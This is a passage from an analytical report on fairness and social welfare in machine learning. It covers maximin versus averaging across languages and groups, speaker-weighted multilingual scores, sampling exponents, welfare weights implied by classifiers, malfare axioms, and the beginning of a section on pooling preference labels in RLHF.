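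The objection rules out the label "Rawlsian" in most of these cases, but developers could still use the rule without the label. A hospital may well owe every group of patients a decent standard of care, whatever Rawls thought. But Rawls answered Harsanyi's antibiotic example by limiting the principle's scope, and anyone who extends the principle to hospital software can't use that answer. They need another reason why a tiny gain for the worst-served group should outweigh a large loss for everyone else.

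### Who can be worst off

Group DRO needs a list of groups before training starts, and it can't treat people as the worst off if the list doesn't separate them from others. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 percent for young women and old men, and 30 percent for old women and young men, with equal numbers of each. The error rate is then 20 percent for women, men, young people and old people, and the disparity appears only when all four combinations of age and sex are compared. Rigobon describes worst-case training on group averages as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them.

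The list can also bring in people who don't seem badly off. Shah and colleagues split each demographic group by the correct answer, for instance into people who would repay a loan and people who wouldn't. They prove that, unless their classifier gives everyone the same answer, at least one group of each kind shares the worst error rate. A lender using it would have to count among the worst off both the good borrowers it rejected and the people it gave loans they couldn't repay. Including the second group may be right if default ruins people, but that choice needs to be justified.

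Training for the worst-off group can still help when the list of groups is imperfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent using the right groups and 37.8 percent when training on the average loss.

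Even a group that seems natural can depend on how the data was collected. Spanish appears in three of Bartelds and colleagues' language sets, each time with recordings from a different source. The ordinary MMS models made 1.8, 5.9 and 7.2 errors per 100 characters on the Spanish recordings in these sets. These error rates reflect the recordings and the rest of the training data as much as how well the models serve Spanish speakers, and they don't show which speakers get the worst transcripts.

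Rigobon prefers to compare individuals, partly because this prevents anyone from choosing groups to suit a result. But the "individuals" in the formula are single data points. About a third of the "no finding" labels that the radiologist checked in the X-ray data were wrong, so the worst-off individual there could easily be a patient whom the model diagnosed correctly and the labeller did not.

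## Multilingual models: averaging over languages or over speakers

The speech recognizers in those tests covered six languages each. A multilingual language model, trained on text in many languages, may cover a hundred or more, and anyone comparing two such models has to combine the scores for all those languages into one verdict. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who tests models A and B in 15 languages. A is more accurate in ten, B in three, and they tie in two.

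Counting wins favours A. But if A wins by 1 point each time and B by 5, B's average is a third of a point higher. If both models do worst in one of the tied languages, maximin ranks them equally.

Choudhury and Deshpande found that when one model was at least as good as the others in every language, researchers chose it. Otherwise, researchers usually took a plain average in which every language counts once, a practice Choudhury and Deshpande call utilitarian. They recommend choosing the model with the highest minimum accuracy across languages, a rule they call "prioritarian or Rawlsian" and which is called maximin in this report.

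### The premises behind maximin

The case for maximin rests on a theorem from the economists Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick. It has four main premises:

1. A model that does at least as well in every language is at least as good.
2. Suppose two models differ in only two languages, and the second model's two scores both lie between the first model's. Then the second model is better.
3. Swapping the names of the languages doesn't change the ranking.
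4. Applying the same increasing function to every accuracy doesn't change the ranking.

The conclusion depends mainly on the second and fourth premises. Suppose model A scores 90 in one language and 40 in another, while model B scores 50 and 41. Under the second premise, model B is better, although it scores 40 points lower in the first language and only 1 point higher in the second. Harsanyi objected to this trade, but its acceptability is assumed here.

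The fourth premise rules out averages. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than 0.5 and 0.4, but taking square roots first reverses the order (0.63 against 0.67). Anyone who thinks the size of a gain matters, including utilitarians and prioritarians, should therefore reject this premise.

Choudhury and Deshpande also offer an argument that starts from weighted averages. Let aⱼ be a model's accuracy in language j and wⱼ the language's weight. If developers can also choose any random mixture of the available models, then

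max over models of (min over weights of Σ wⱼaⱼ) = min over weights of (max over models of Σ wⱼaⱼ).

The left side is the highest attainable minimum accuracy, and the right side is the best weighted average under the least favourable weights. Suppose model A scores 0.9 and 0.5 in two languages, and model B scores 0.6 and 0.7. The least favourable weights are 40 and 60 percent, which give both models an average of 0.66. Sending a random fifth of the queries to A and the rest to B gives an accuracy of 0.66 in each language, the highest minimum that any mixture can reach.

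Without mixtures, the highest minimum is B's 0.6 and the two sides differ. But a team that can run both models does better by sending each query to the stronger model for its language, which gives 0.9 and 0.7 and removes the need to choose.

Like Mohri and colleagues' case for worst-case training on phones, the argument assumes that the right weights are unknown. A utilitarian who knows roughly how many people speak each language has no reason to plan for the least favourable weights.

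### How the rule changes the choice of model

On the XTREME benchmark, the model XLM-R had the highest average score on all nine tasks. Under maximin, which ranks models by their score in their worst language, another model, MMTE, would come first on three of them. The table gives average scores, with worst-language scores in brackets.

| Task | XLM-R | MMTE |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 (15.9) | 72.3 (43.1) |
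| Answering questions | 65.1 (31.9) | 58.1 (49.9) |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 (1.3) | 58.3 (3.9) |

In tagging parts of speech, MMTE raises the minimum score by 27 points and lowers the average by only 0.3, so even a mild prioritarian might prefer it. In finding names, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the minimum from 1.3 to 3.9, which is still too low to be useful. Under maximin, MMTE is clearly better in both cases.

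On another benchmark, XGLUE, the average and maximin gave different results on only two of nine tasks, and the differences in the minimum were about a point or less.

The rule has a larger effect on the choice of training language. Developers often teach a model a task with examples in one language and then use it in all the others. In one experiment, training in Spanish, Greek or Turkish gave the best averages. Under maximin, the best choice is Swahili, which had the lowest accuracy for most choices of training language. Training on Swahili examples probably helps most in Swahili itself, and so raises the minimum.

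Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to check languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule. This check can determine the result under maximin, which counts only the lowest score, because that score may come from an unreliable test set.

### Weighting languages by their speakers

The same paper found no study that used a weighted average, presumably because weights are hard to justify. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a family of weights based on the number of speakers. Language l has utility uₗ, its performance divided by the best possible performance, and nₗ speakers. Its share of demand is

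dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ n^τ,

and the global score is M = Σ dₗuₗ. At τ = 1, every speaker counts equally. At τ = 0, every language does.

Suppose three languages have 1,000 million, 10 million and 1 million speakers, and utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The third column of the table shows how much one speaker of the smallest language counts compared with one speaker of the largest. The last column shows which language would raise the score most if its technology became perfect.

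| τ | Score | Relative weight of a speaker | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | Largest language |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 63 | Largest language |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 126 | Middle language |
| 0 | 0.53 | 1,000 | Smallest language |

The exponent τ changes only the weights and adds no curvature. Lowering τ helps the smallest language because it is small, however well it is served, so it would still help if that language's utility were 0.95.

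In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance*, the scores at τ = 1 for the technology of 2021 were 0.64 for producing inflected word forms, 0.63 for parsing sentences, 0.42 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.36 for answering questions and 0.32 for speech synthesis. For translation, the score was 0.49 into English, 0.36 into Spanish and 0.10 into Bengali, although the appendix gives 0.27 for English.

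Comparing tasks is risky because "the best possible performance" means something different for each. For translation, it is the score for translating between Serbian and Croatian, which are so similar that a good translation between unrelated languages can look mediocre by comparison.

At τ = 0, translation to and from English scored about 0.005, because published results covered 101 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages and the rest counted as zero. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.449 for finding names in text when speakers count equally and 0.0067 when languages do. The submitted systems covered 60 of 6,671 languages, and 59 percent of people speak one of those 60. Within the covered languages, the average works out at about 0.75 either way. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from languages without results, and adding a test set for one of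 them can raise the score even if no system has improved.

The choice of τ strongly affects which languages look most urgent. For translation from English, Blasi and colleagues list Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali first at τ = 1, and Malayalam, Kurdish and Tatar at τ = 0.01. Researchers' priorities followed neither list. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. In the translation studies they collected, German appeared 58 times and Bengali twice.

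Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, chose τ = 1 to measure benefit to people. They also added the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when performance is equal across languages and approaches 1 when the technology works for only one language. Their coefficient counts each language once, so Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers, has the same weight as Hindi, with 692 million.

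The combination can reward levelling down. Suppose the two larger languages in the example have utilities of 0.5 and the smallest has 0.9. Cutting the smallest to 0.5 helps nobody, but it lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0 and the speaker-weighted score by only 0.0004. Khanuja and colleagues give equal weight to raising the score and lowering the coefficient when they divide a budget for labelling data. A developer who ranked finished models the same way would prefer the model that serves the small language worse.

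### The same exponent in training

Developers use a similar formula to decide how much text in each language a model sees. They draw text from language l with probability proportional to sₗ^α, where sₗ is the amount of text available. At α = 1 every sentence has the same chance of selection, and at α = 0 every language gets an equal share. (Papers often give the "temperature", which is 1/α, and some confusingly call it τ.)

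A common value of α is 0.3, which *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) uses for 104 languages. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then gets about eight times the share of the sampled text, so each sentence in the smaller language counts about 126 times as much as one in the larger. The shares also depend on which languages are included. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the sampling method of XLM and XLM-R. With the same formula, English makes up 19.4 percent of its sampled text when there are 12 languages and 5.7 percent when there are 200.

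Researchers sometimes choose the exponent to match an older model's training data. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study focused on Southeast Asian languages, sets α to about 0.83, which lowers the share of English from 94.3 to 89.7 percent, its share in the training data of Meta's Llama 2. This nearly doubles the combined weight of the other languages, but the exact increase depends on the data mix Meta used in 2023.

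Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the exponent in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models, keeping English at 40 percent of the text and dividing the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, either in their natural proportions or in a flatter mix (α = 0.3). Average scores on English tests were about 50 percent with natural proportions and 42 to 44 percent with the flatter mix, even though the amount of English was the same.

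They suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get less text in the flatter mix. But with 25 other languages, the loss on English text was almost identical under the two mixes (2.678 and 2.675), so someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that English speakers were no worse off.

For the other languages, going from 25 to 400 languages raised the loss by up to about 0.1 under the flatter mix and hardly changed it under natural proportions. Foroutan and colleagues blame the increase on the poor quality of much of the text in very small languages, which the flatter mix uses more often. Repeating a small collection of text can also lead a model to memorize it. So a larger training share doesn't guarantee that a model will work better in a small language, and cleaning or collecting text may help its speakers more.

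Flattening can still help. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which covers 12 languages, found that flattening improved results in languages with little text but made English and Russian worse. The paper kept natural proportions because English and Russian were its priorities.

The conflict depends partly on the training budget. When Foroutan and colleagues fixed the total amount of text, adding more English eventually worsened performance in the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens (pieces of words) of other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages stayed about the same, even with English at 60 percent. The order of training may matter too. The Gamayun team began with 37 percent English and later moved to about 70 percent. Their model matched one trained with over 70 percent English throughout when tested in English, and beat it in other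 languages. But when Foroutan's team started with English and added other languages later, performance in those languages showed no lasting benefit.

The amount of text in a language is also a poor proxy for its number of speakers. Suppose one language has 100 million speakers and 1 gigabyte of text, while another has 10 million speakers and 100 gigabytes. With natural proportions, each speaker of the second language gets 1,000 times the weight of a speaker of the first. With α = 0.3 the ratio is about 40, and with α = 0 it is 10. No exponent between 0 and 1 gives these speakers equal weight, so developers who want equal weights have to use speaker numbers directly.

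### The gap in 2026

The best models have narrowed the gap between languages, though not equally on every task. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average translation scores rose across successive models from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with a lot of text and from 0.33 to 0.51 for those with little, where the best recent models reach about 0.74. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 86.5 on scientific reasoning in English and 86.1 in Southeast Asian languages with little text. The gap was wider on answering questions about a passage, where it scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in those languages.

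People who use other models can face a much larger gap. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored translations through a series of languages. Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 for languages with plenty of text and 79.4 for those with little. The next-best model for languages with little text scored 64.4. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than in African languages on average.

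*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on only 50 questions and found gaps of 13.8 to 16.7 points between English and either Kazakh or Mongolian. Answers in the latter two languages were less accurate but still fluent. These errors are hard for users to notice, so user satisfaction may understate the harm.

These tests leave out most of the world's languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Among languages with at least one model, the number of models is roughly proportional to the number of speakers raised to the power 0.31. A language with 1,000 times as many speakers therefore has about nine times as many models, much as if developers had divided their efforts with τ = 0.3.

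No one chose that exponent, and speaker numbers explain only about 30 percent of the variation in model counts on a logarithmic scale. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The count measures developers' efforts and doesn't show whether the models work well.

### Languages or speakers

Choudhury and Deshpande defend treating "language as an entity". They argue that if a language stood for its users, researchers would have to measure how useful a system is to those people, which benchmarks don't do. For example, a predictive keyboard may be worth far more to them than a program that labels parts of speech.

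That is a good reason to count languages equally in a scientific test. If researchers want to know whether a method works for many kinds of grammar, each language is one test case, however many speakers it has. But it doesn't show that languages have interests of their own. A parser's mistakes in Tamil can harm Tamil speakers, but not the language itself. If only people have well-being, the plain average across languages is not utilitarian, because it can give one person's gain 1,000 times the weight of another's.

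The best argument for going beyond speaker numbers is based on rights. Occhini and colleagues cite the UN declaration on indigenous peoples, which recognizes a right to "revitalise, use, develop and transmit" their languages. That right is no weaker when few people hold it. But the right supports a minimum standard for every language better than it supports equal weights in an average, because an average can rise while one language stays at zero.

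A language may also matter to people who don't speak it, including the descendants of its last speakers. Counting only today's speakers leaves these people out. Their interest could justify spending more on a small language if the technology would help keep it in use, though whether a chatbot does that is an empirical question. Equal weights are a crude way to account for their interest, because they also favour Latin, which can no longer be saved from extinction, and Esperanto, which already gets far more attention than its number of native speakers would suggest.

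To count languages equally, someone must also decide where one language ends and another begins. Suppose linguists reclassify the largest language in the earlier example as ten languages with 100 million speakers each, all with a utility of 0.9. At τ = 0 the global score rises from 0.53 to 0.81, although nobody's technology has changed. At τ = 1 it stays at 0.90. Researchers draw these boundaries differently in practice. Blasi and colleagues combined the varieties of Chinese when they counted speakers, while Occhini and colleagues list Wu Chinese separately, with about 80 million speakers.

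Values of τ between 0 and 1 are hard to defend as a compromise. Song and colleagues chose 0.4 to balance speakers and languages, but readers can't tell from that number how much of the score reflects each. A developer who cares about both could add the two scores with stated weights, such as 80 percent for speakers and 20 percent for languages, so that anyone who disagreed could dispute the weights directly.

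Speaker numbers are still an imperfect measure of need. Nearly all Breton speakers can switch to French, while someone who speaks only a badly served language has no alternative. Setting τ = 1 counts them equally, but a utilitarian should give more weight to improvements for the person with no alternative, because better technology would help them more.

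## Classifiers: the welfare weights a decision rule implies

A lender with money for two loans can't approve three applicants, whereas better translation software can help speakers of many languages at once. Many lenders use a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict which applicants will repay and which will default. Developers train the classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, and its output then determines who gets a loan. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) treat that output as an allocation of a scarce good and ask how much a planner would have to value each person's well-being to choose the same allocation.

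### Recovering the weights

The planner has a fixed budget and maximizes Σ wᵢuᵢ, where person i's well-being uᵢ depends on how much of the good they receive. Hu and Chen assume that more of the good always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. At the best allocation, moving a little from one person to another can't raise the total. So if mᵢ is what person i would gain from a little more, wᵢmᵢ must be the same for everyone, which gives

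wᵢ = k / mᵢ,

where k is a constant. The people who would gain least from a little more have the largest weights.

Suppose a model divides $4,000 of credit, giving Ana $3,000 and Ben $1,000. If well-being rises with the logarithm of credit, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to Ben as to Ana, so the split implies welfare weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. If well-being rises with the square root of credit instead, the same split implies weights of about 0.63 and 0.37.

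Most loan decisions are yes or no. Hu and Chen say the result still holds if mᵢ stands for the whole gain from being approved. In the next example, the lender counts each default and each refusal of someone who would have repaid as one mistake, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 percent.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Gain from a loan | Decision | Weight from the formula |
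|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90% | 2 | Approved | 0.465 |
| David | 80% | 4 | Approved | 0.233 |
| Elif | 40% | 8 | Refused | 0.116 |
| Femi | 30% | 5 | Refused | 0.186 |

A planner with two loans and equal weights would choose Elif and Femi, for a total gain of 13 instead of 6. With the weights in the last column, every applicant's weighted gain is 0.93, so the planner would be as happy to approve Carla and David as any other pair. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula uses only the gains, so it produces the same weights whoever the classifier approves.

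The decisions do set some limits on the weights. For the planner to accept the lender's choice, Carla's weight must be at least four times Elif's, because Elif would gain four times as much as Carla, and at least 2.5 times Femi's. David's must be at least twice Elif's and 1.25 times Femi's. Weights of 0.50 for Carla, 0.30 for David, 0.08 for Elif and 0.12 for Femi make lending to Carla and David the planner's only best choice. Many other sets of weights do too. The decisions don't limit Carla's weight relative to David's, since both got loans.

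### Outcomes and motives

The lender in this example knows nothing about the gains and looks only at the chance of repaying. It seems to value Carla four times as much as Elif because the people most likely to repay happen to gain the least. If Carla and David gained the most instead, the same rule would make the lender appear utilitarian.

Such weights exist for every possible allocation, even one drawn by lot, so finding them is not evidence that anyone held the values they express. They do describe how the outcome treats people, which can be useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the public would accept a rule under which Carla's gains have to count four times as much as Elif's.

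The implied weights also don't separate weighting from curvature. Even if a prioritarian planner weights everyone equally, an observer who assumes a plain weighted sum will record the planner's extra concern for badly off people as larger weights on them. Hu and Chen write maximin as a weighted sum with all the weight on the worst-off person. This works only for small changes, because a fixed weight of 1 on Ben would give him the whole $4,000, while maximin would stop favouring him once Ana was worse off than he was.

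Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, studied Mexico's anti-poverty program PROGRESA. They estimated how much each household benefited and then worked out which welfare weights would fit the program's allocation. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more. The implied weight on them was lower than on others, so a planner who valued everyone equally would have favoured them even more strongly.

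Officials may have cared just as much about indigenous families but not known how much those families would gain, which researchers could estimate only from data on the program's effects. The implied welfare weights also depend on how much the planner values one outcome relative to another, as Björkegren and colleagues make explicit.

No positive welfare weight can explain giving someone a good that harms them. If a loan would ruin Femi, a planner who cares about Femi at all would not approve it, even with money to spare. Hu and Chen exclude this case by assuming that the good being allocated always helps the person who receives it.

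### Stricter parity, fewer loans

Developers who worry about how a classifier treats different groups often add a parity constraint, which limits the difference in some statistic between the groups to at most ε. Hu and Chen studied support vector machines, classifiers that separate approvals from refusals with a single flat boundary. Their constraint limits the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary. This covariance is commonly used in place of the gap in approval rates because it is easier to optimize. They measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who are approved.

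Once the constraint affects the result, tightening it always raises the lender's training loss, because fewer boundaries are allowed. The effect on applicants is less predictable. If ε falls only slightly, the boundary moves without crossing anyone, so every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the lender is worse off. If ε keeps falling, the boundary eventually crosses someone, who may lose a loan without anyone else getting one.

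Both groups can lose when the change is larger. Suppose approvals fall from 50 to 40 per 100 people in one group and from 30 to 28 in the other. The gap narrows from 20 points to 12, but the second group, which the constraint was presumably meant to help, gets fewer loans. This is worse than the levelling down in the lung cancer example, where only the better-served group lost. Hu and Chen found the same uneven pattern for men and women in the Adult census data, where some stricter classifiers led to worse results than more permissive ones.

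This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to rank one option at least as high as another if everybody is at least as well off under the first. When the boundary moves past one person and she loses her loan, she and the lender prefer the old classifier, and nobody else is affected. A planner who always prefers the smaller ε must still rank the new classifier higher.

The case of the single lost loan shows a violation of the Pareto principle. The fall in both groups' totals in the example with 50 and 30 approvals doesn't by itself show one, because the principle applies to individuals. Perhaps 15 people lost loans and three others gained them, and those three prefer the stricter classifier.

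The problem comes partly from using one boundary for everyone. Suppose the lender could set a separate cutoff for each group and approve the most reliable applicants in each first. It could then narrow the gap in approval rates with the least added loss by approving more people in one group, fewer in the other, or both. It would never have to refuse more people in both groups. However, the law may forbid separate cutoffs.

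Someone who values parity can reply that it was never meant to maximize welfare. Hu and Chen accept that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. A lender that holds two groups to different standards may wrong the applicants it treats worse, even if they end up no poorer, much as a rigged election wrongs voters even if the better candidate wins. On this view, the Pareto principle is too narrow because it is based only on how well off people are.

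That seems right for some kinds of parity, but it can't justify every reduction in ε. If a stricter limit changes no decisions, no applicant is treated differently, so the limit corrects no wrong. Defenders of parity also need to explain why an applicant has a claim to a particular covariance between group membership and distance from a boundary.

### A floor under welfare

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, put welfare into the training itself. They minimize the usual loss, but only among models that satisfy

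(1/n) Σ bᵢ^α ≥ τ.

Here bᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from the prediction, and τ is the lowest average the developers will accept. The exponent α expresses attitudes to risk. At α = 1, only the average benefit matters. When α is between 0 and 1, an extra unit of benefit counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot.

To justify the formula, they ask a developer to choose a model from behind a veil of ignorance, as a risk-averse person who could be anyone the model classifies. They call this Rawlsian, but it is Harsanyi's lottery, because the developer has an equal chance of being each person and maximizes expected utility. Rawls's maximin rule follows only in the limit, as risk aversion grows without bound.

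In one example from Heidari and colleagues, model A gives each of five people a benefit of 0.80, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Someone who cares only about equality prefers A. So does a follower of maximin, because A's lowest benefit is slightly higher. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.894 and D scores 0.996, so Heidari and colleagues prefer D.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffended. A defendant gets a benefit of 0 if the model wrongly predicts reoffending, 1 if the prediction is correct, and 1.5 if the model wrongly predicts no reoffending. A defendant correctly predicted to reoffend therefore gets the same benefit as one correctly predicted not to, although the first may be locked up and the second released. The numbers measure how people fare compared with what they supposedly deserve. Measuring benefit this way is a substantial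 moral judgment, and it comes before anyone chooses α or τ.

The choice of α then determines the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake. Correcting a wrongful prediction of reoffending raises the person's benefit from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the sum whatever α is. Giving someone an undeserved favourable prediction adds 1.5^α − 1, which is 0.38 at α = 0.8 and 0.08 at α = 0.2. One such correction therefore counts as much as about 2.6 undeserved favourable predictions at α = 0.8 and about 12 at α = 0.2.

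Raising τ or lowering α made the predictions less accurate. On COMPAS, a higher τ also narrowed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants. The gap in wrongful predictions of reoffending eventually reached zero because the model gave everyone a prediction at least as favourable as the truth, which a model can also do by labelling everyone as safe.

The other dataset covers crime rates in 1,994 US communities. There, the gap in average predictions between mostly white communities and the rest fell at first and then rose, because the model met the higher floors mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model can predict the data perfectly and τ is above 1, the best model adds exactly τ^(1/α) − 1 to every true value. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, every prediction rises by 0.21 on a scale where the true values run from 0 to 1.

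Unlike the budget in Hu and Chen's planning problem, the floor doesn't limit total benefits, so it allows the model to give everyone a large benefit. It also counts benefits only to the people the model classifies. Harm to a future victim of a released defendant counts only through the accuracy loss, which was not designed to measure it.

### Malfare: welfare rules for losses

Converting losses into benefits requires choices like these, and different choices can lead to different models. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, avoids the conversion by deriving a formula for malfare, the combined harm to a population, directly from axioms. Five of them come from standard welfare economics:

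- If someone's loss rises and nobody's falls, malfare rises.
- Swapping people's names, along with their weights, changes nothing.
- Tiny changes in losses never make the ranking jump.
- People whose losses are the same under two models don't affect the comparison between them.
- Multiplying everyone's loss by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

By a known theorem, any rule that satisfies all five axioms ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of powers or logarithms of the losses. Cousins adds two axioms about units: doubling every loss must double malfare, and malfare must be 1 when everyone's loss is 1. Only the weighted power mean of the losses satisfies these as well. The last axiom requires that malfare not rise when harm shifts from a worse-off person to a better-off one and the total stays the same. This requirement restricts the exponent p to 1 or more.

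Cousins's conclusion that power means are effectively the only reasonable family depends heavily on the axiom about multiplying losses. Tilted training violates that axiom but has a rival property: adding the same amount to everyone's loss doesn't change how it ranks models. Which property matters more depends on whether a loss of zero is meaningful. In speech recognition, even the best possible model may have a loss well above zero, so the case for preferring power means is weak.

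Cousins shows that minimizing malfare is usually not the same as maximizing welfare with well-being set to minus the loss, because most power means don't work with negative numbers. Developers can subtract each loss from a constant β to make well-being positive, but then β affects the result. For the four models that served Ana and Ben, Nash welfare is highest for P with β = 1. With β = 2, the products for M, N, P and R are 2.73, 3.08, 3.06 and 2.96, so N comes first. As β grows, every rule with a finite exponent approaches the plain average. For losses with no upper limit, such as log loss, no β is large enough to keep well-being positive in every case.

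Among power means, only the plain average and the worst-case rule remain the same rule when the sign changes. This limit doesn't apply to prioritarianism in general. Squared loss, for example, is still prioritarian when well-being is minus the loss.

Malfare is easier to estimate than Nash welfare. An error in the groups' mean losses never produces a larger error in malfare, but Nash welfare can be far more sensitive. Suppose everyone in one group gets a benefit of 1, while in another group one person in 100 gets 1 and the rest get nothing. Nash welfare is then √(1 × 0.01), or 0.1. A sample of 50 people from the second group has about a 60 percent chance of including nobody who benefits. The estimate would then be zero, so an error of 0.01 in the group's average would produce an error of 0.1 in Nash welfare.

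Cousins also trained classifiers on the Adult data to minimize malfare across five racial groups, weighted by population, while raising p from 1 to 32. At p = 1, small and marginalized groups did badly. As p rose, most of the early improvement went to Black people, who make up 9.6 percent of the data. At higher values, Native Americans, who make up about 1 percent, improved sharply. Training losses generally rose for white and Asian people. Results on new data also tended to improve for the badly served groups, but overfitting worsened as p rose.

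Before combining the losses in this experiment, Cousins also divided each group's loss by the share of its members who earn at least $50,000, to correct for unequal numbers of high earners. If the shares were 10 and 25 percent, this would multiply the first group's loss by 10 and the second's by 4. The scaling is easy to overlook, but it affects which group counts as worst off, even under the worst-case rule.

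### Learning a welfare function from decisions

A series of decisions can sometimes separate weights from curvature, though a single allocation can't. Suppose an official chooses between well-being of 7 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben. Choosing the second option could mean that Ben has a large weight or that the official has extra concern for whoever is worse off. If the two people are swapped, the options become 2 for Ana and 7 for Ben, or 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben. An official who gives Ben 75 percent of the weight, with no curvature, now chooses the first option, while one who weights them equally and follows maximin or Nash welfare still chooses the second.

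Pardeshi and colleagues studied how many such comparisons are needed to recover the weights and exponent of a power-mean welfare function. Their method tries many exponents, fits the weights for each and keeps the combination that best matches the judgments. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of people, so the bound less than doubles from 18 people to 180. If the weights are also unknown, the same increase in people raises the bound about 18-fold. They proved similar bounds for officials who sometimes make mistakes, including when mistakes are more likely between nearly equal options.

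For realistic data, Pardeshi and colleagues turned to a US nonprofit that sends donated food to hundreds of organizations. Earlier researchers had modeled the preferences of 18 people involved, including donors, volunteers and staff, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. The well-being numbers came from these models, but the welfare judgments were artificial. Pardeshi and colleagues chose an exponent and random weights, generated judgments from them, added noise and checked whether the method could recover the exponent and weights. It recovered them more accurately with more data and less noise.

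This shows that the method can recover a welfare function when one exists, but not that the nonprofit's staff had one. At least one simulation also used an implausible welfare function, with an exponent of 2.72, which makes welfare higher when well-being is distributed less equally. Exponents were harder to recover from comparisons than from numerical welfare scores. Negative exponents, which express the strongest concern for the worst off, seemed especially hard to recover.

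Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using the method to understand pandemic decisions such as closing schools, on the assumption that officials were trying to maximize some measure of social welfare. Officials also had to consider the law, public compliance and what other states were doing. Because the method allows only weights and an exponent, these considerations would all appear as concern for particular people. The method also takes estimates of everyone's well-being as given, so if they understate how much closures harmed children, officials who closed schools will seem to care less about children than they did. The researchers list inaccurate estimates of well-being and the restriction to power means among the method's limits, and note that it could require too many resources to run for a whole country.

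### Choosing the welfare function in advance

Rosenfeld and Xu want developers to state a welfare function before training, instead of leaving others to reconstruct one afterwards. In 2025 they proposed making social welfare a core principle of machine learning, alongside the field's usual concerns with fitting the data and working on new cases. They want it to shape courses, peer review and the design of systems. They think developers of any system that affects people should be able to say what is scarce, who gets it and how people will respond.

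Most of the work above does not address the last of these questions. Suppose a correct prediction is worth three times as much to Ben as to Ana, and the developers weight their examples accordingly. That makes sense if the developers know the values, but if they have to ask, Ana has a reason to exaggerate. Once both claim the higher value, their weights are equal and the system serves Ben no better than it did without weighting. Loan applicants can also change the data the classifier receives, and when the number of loans is fixed, an applicant who gets a loan this way leaves one fewer for the others.

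Rosenfeld and Xu consider the objection that more data and better models will solve these problems without help from economics. They reply that scarcity is inherent in social systems, though they admit they may be proven wrong. Even a perfect classifier would have to refuse someone if three reliable applicants sought two loans. They also discuss keeping the two fields separate, with engineers making predictions and policymakers deciding how to use them. They think this won't be enough, citing fairness research that had to bring social aims into the training objective.

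Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge critics' more basic objection to welfare economics, that it requires comparing well-being across people and needs a planner to choose the weights. They mention Amartya Sen's capabilities approach as an alternative, which is based on what people are able to do and be instead of how much value they get. Their own main formula is a weighted sum, so any extra concern for the worst off has to come through the weights. They leave the choice of weights to a social planner, who might be a government or the company's own management, and those two are unlikely to choose the same ones.

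## Preference labels pooled into one reward model

Companies that train chatbots rarely state a welfare function of the kind Rosenfeld and Xu ask for, but their training method contains something close to one. They ask many people to compare the chatbot's answers, then combine the judgments into one score per answer, even though people often disagree about which answer is better. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

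### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing answer y over answer z depends on the difference between their scores:

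P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

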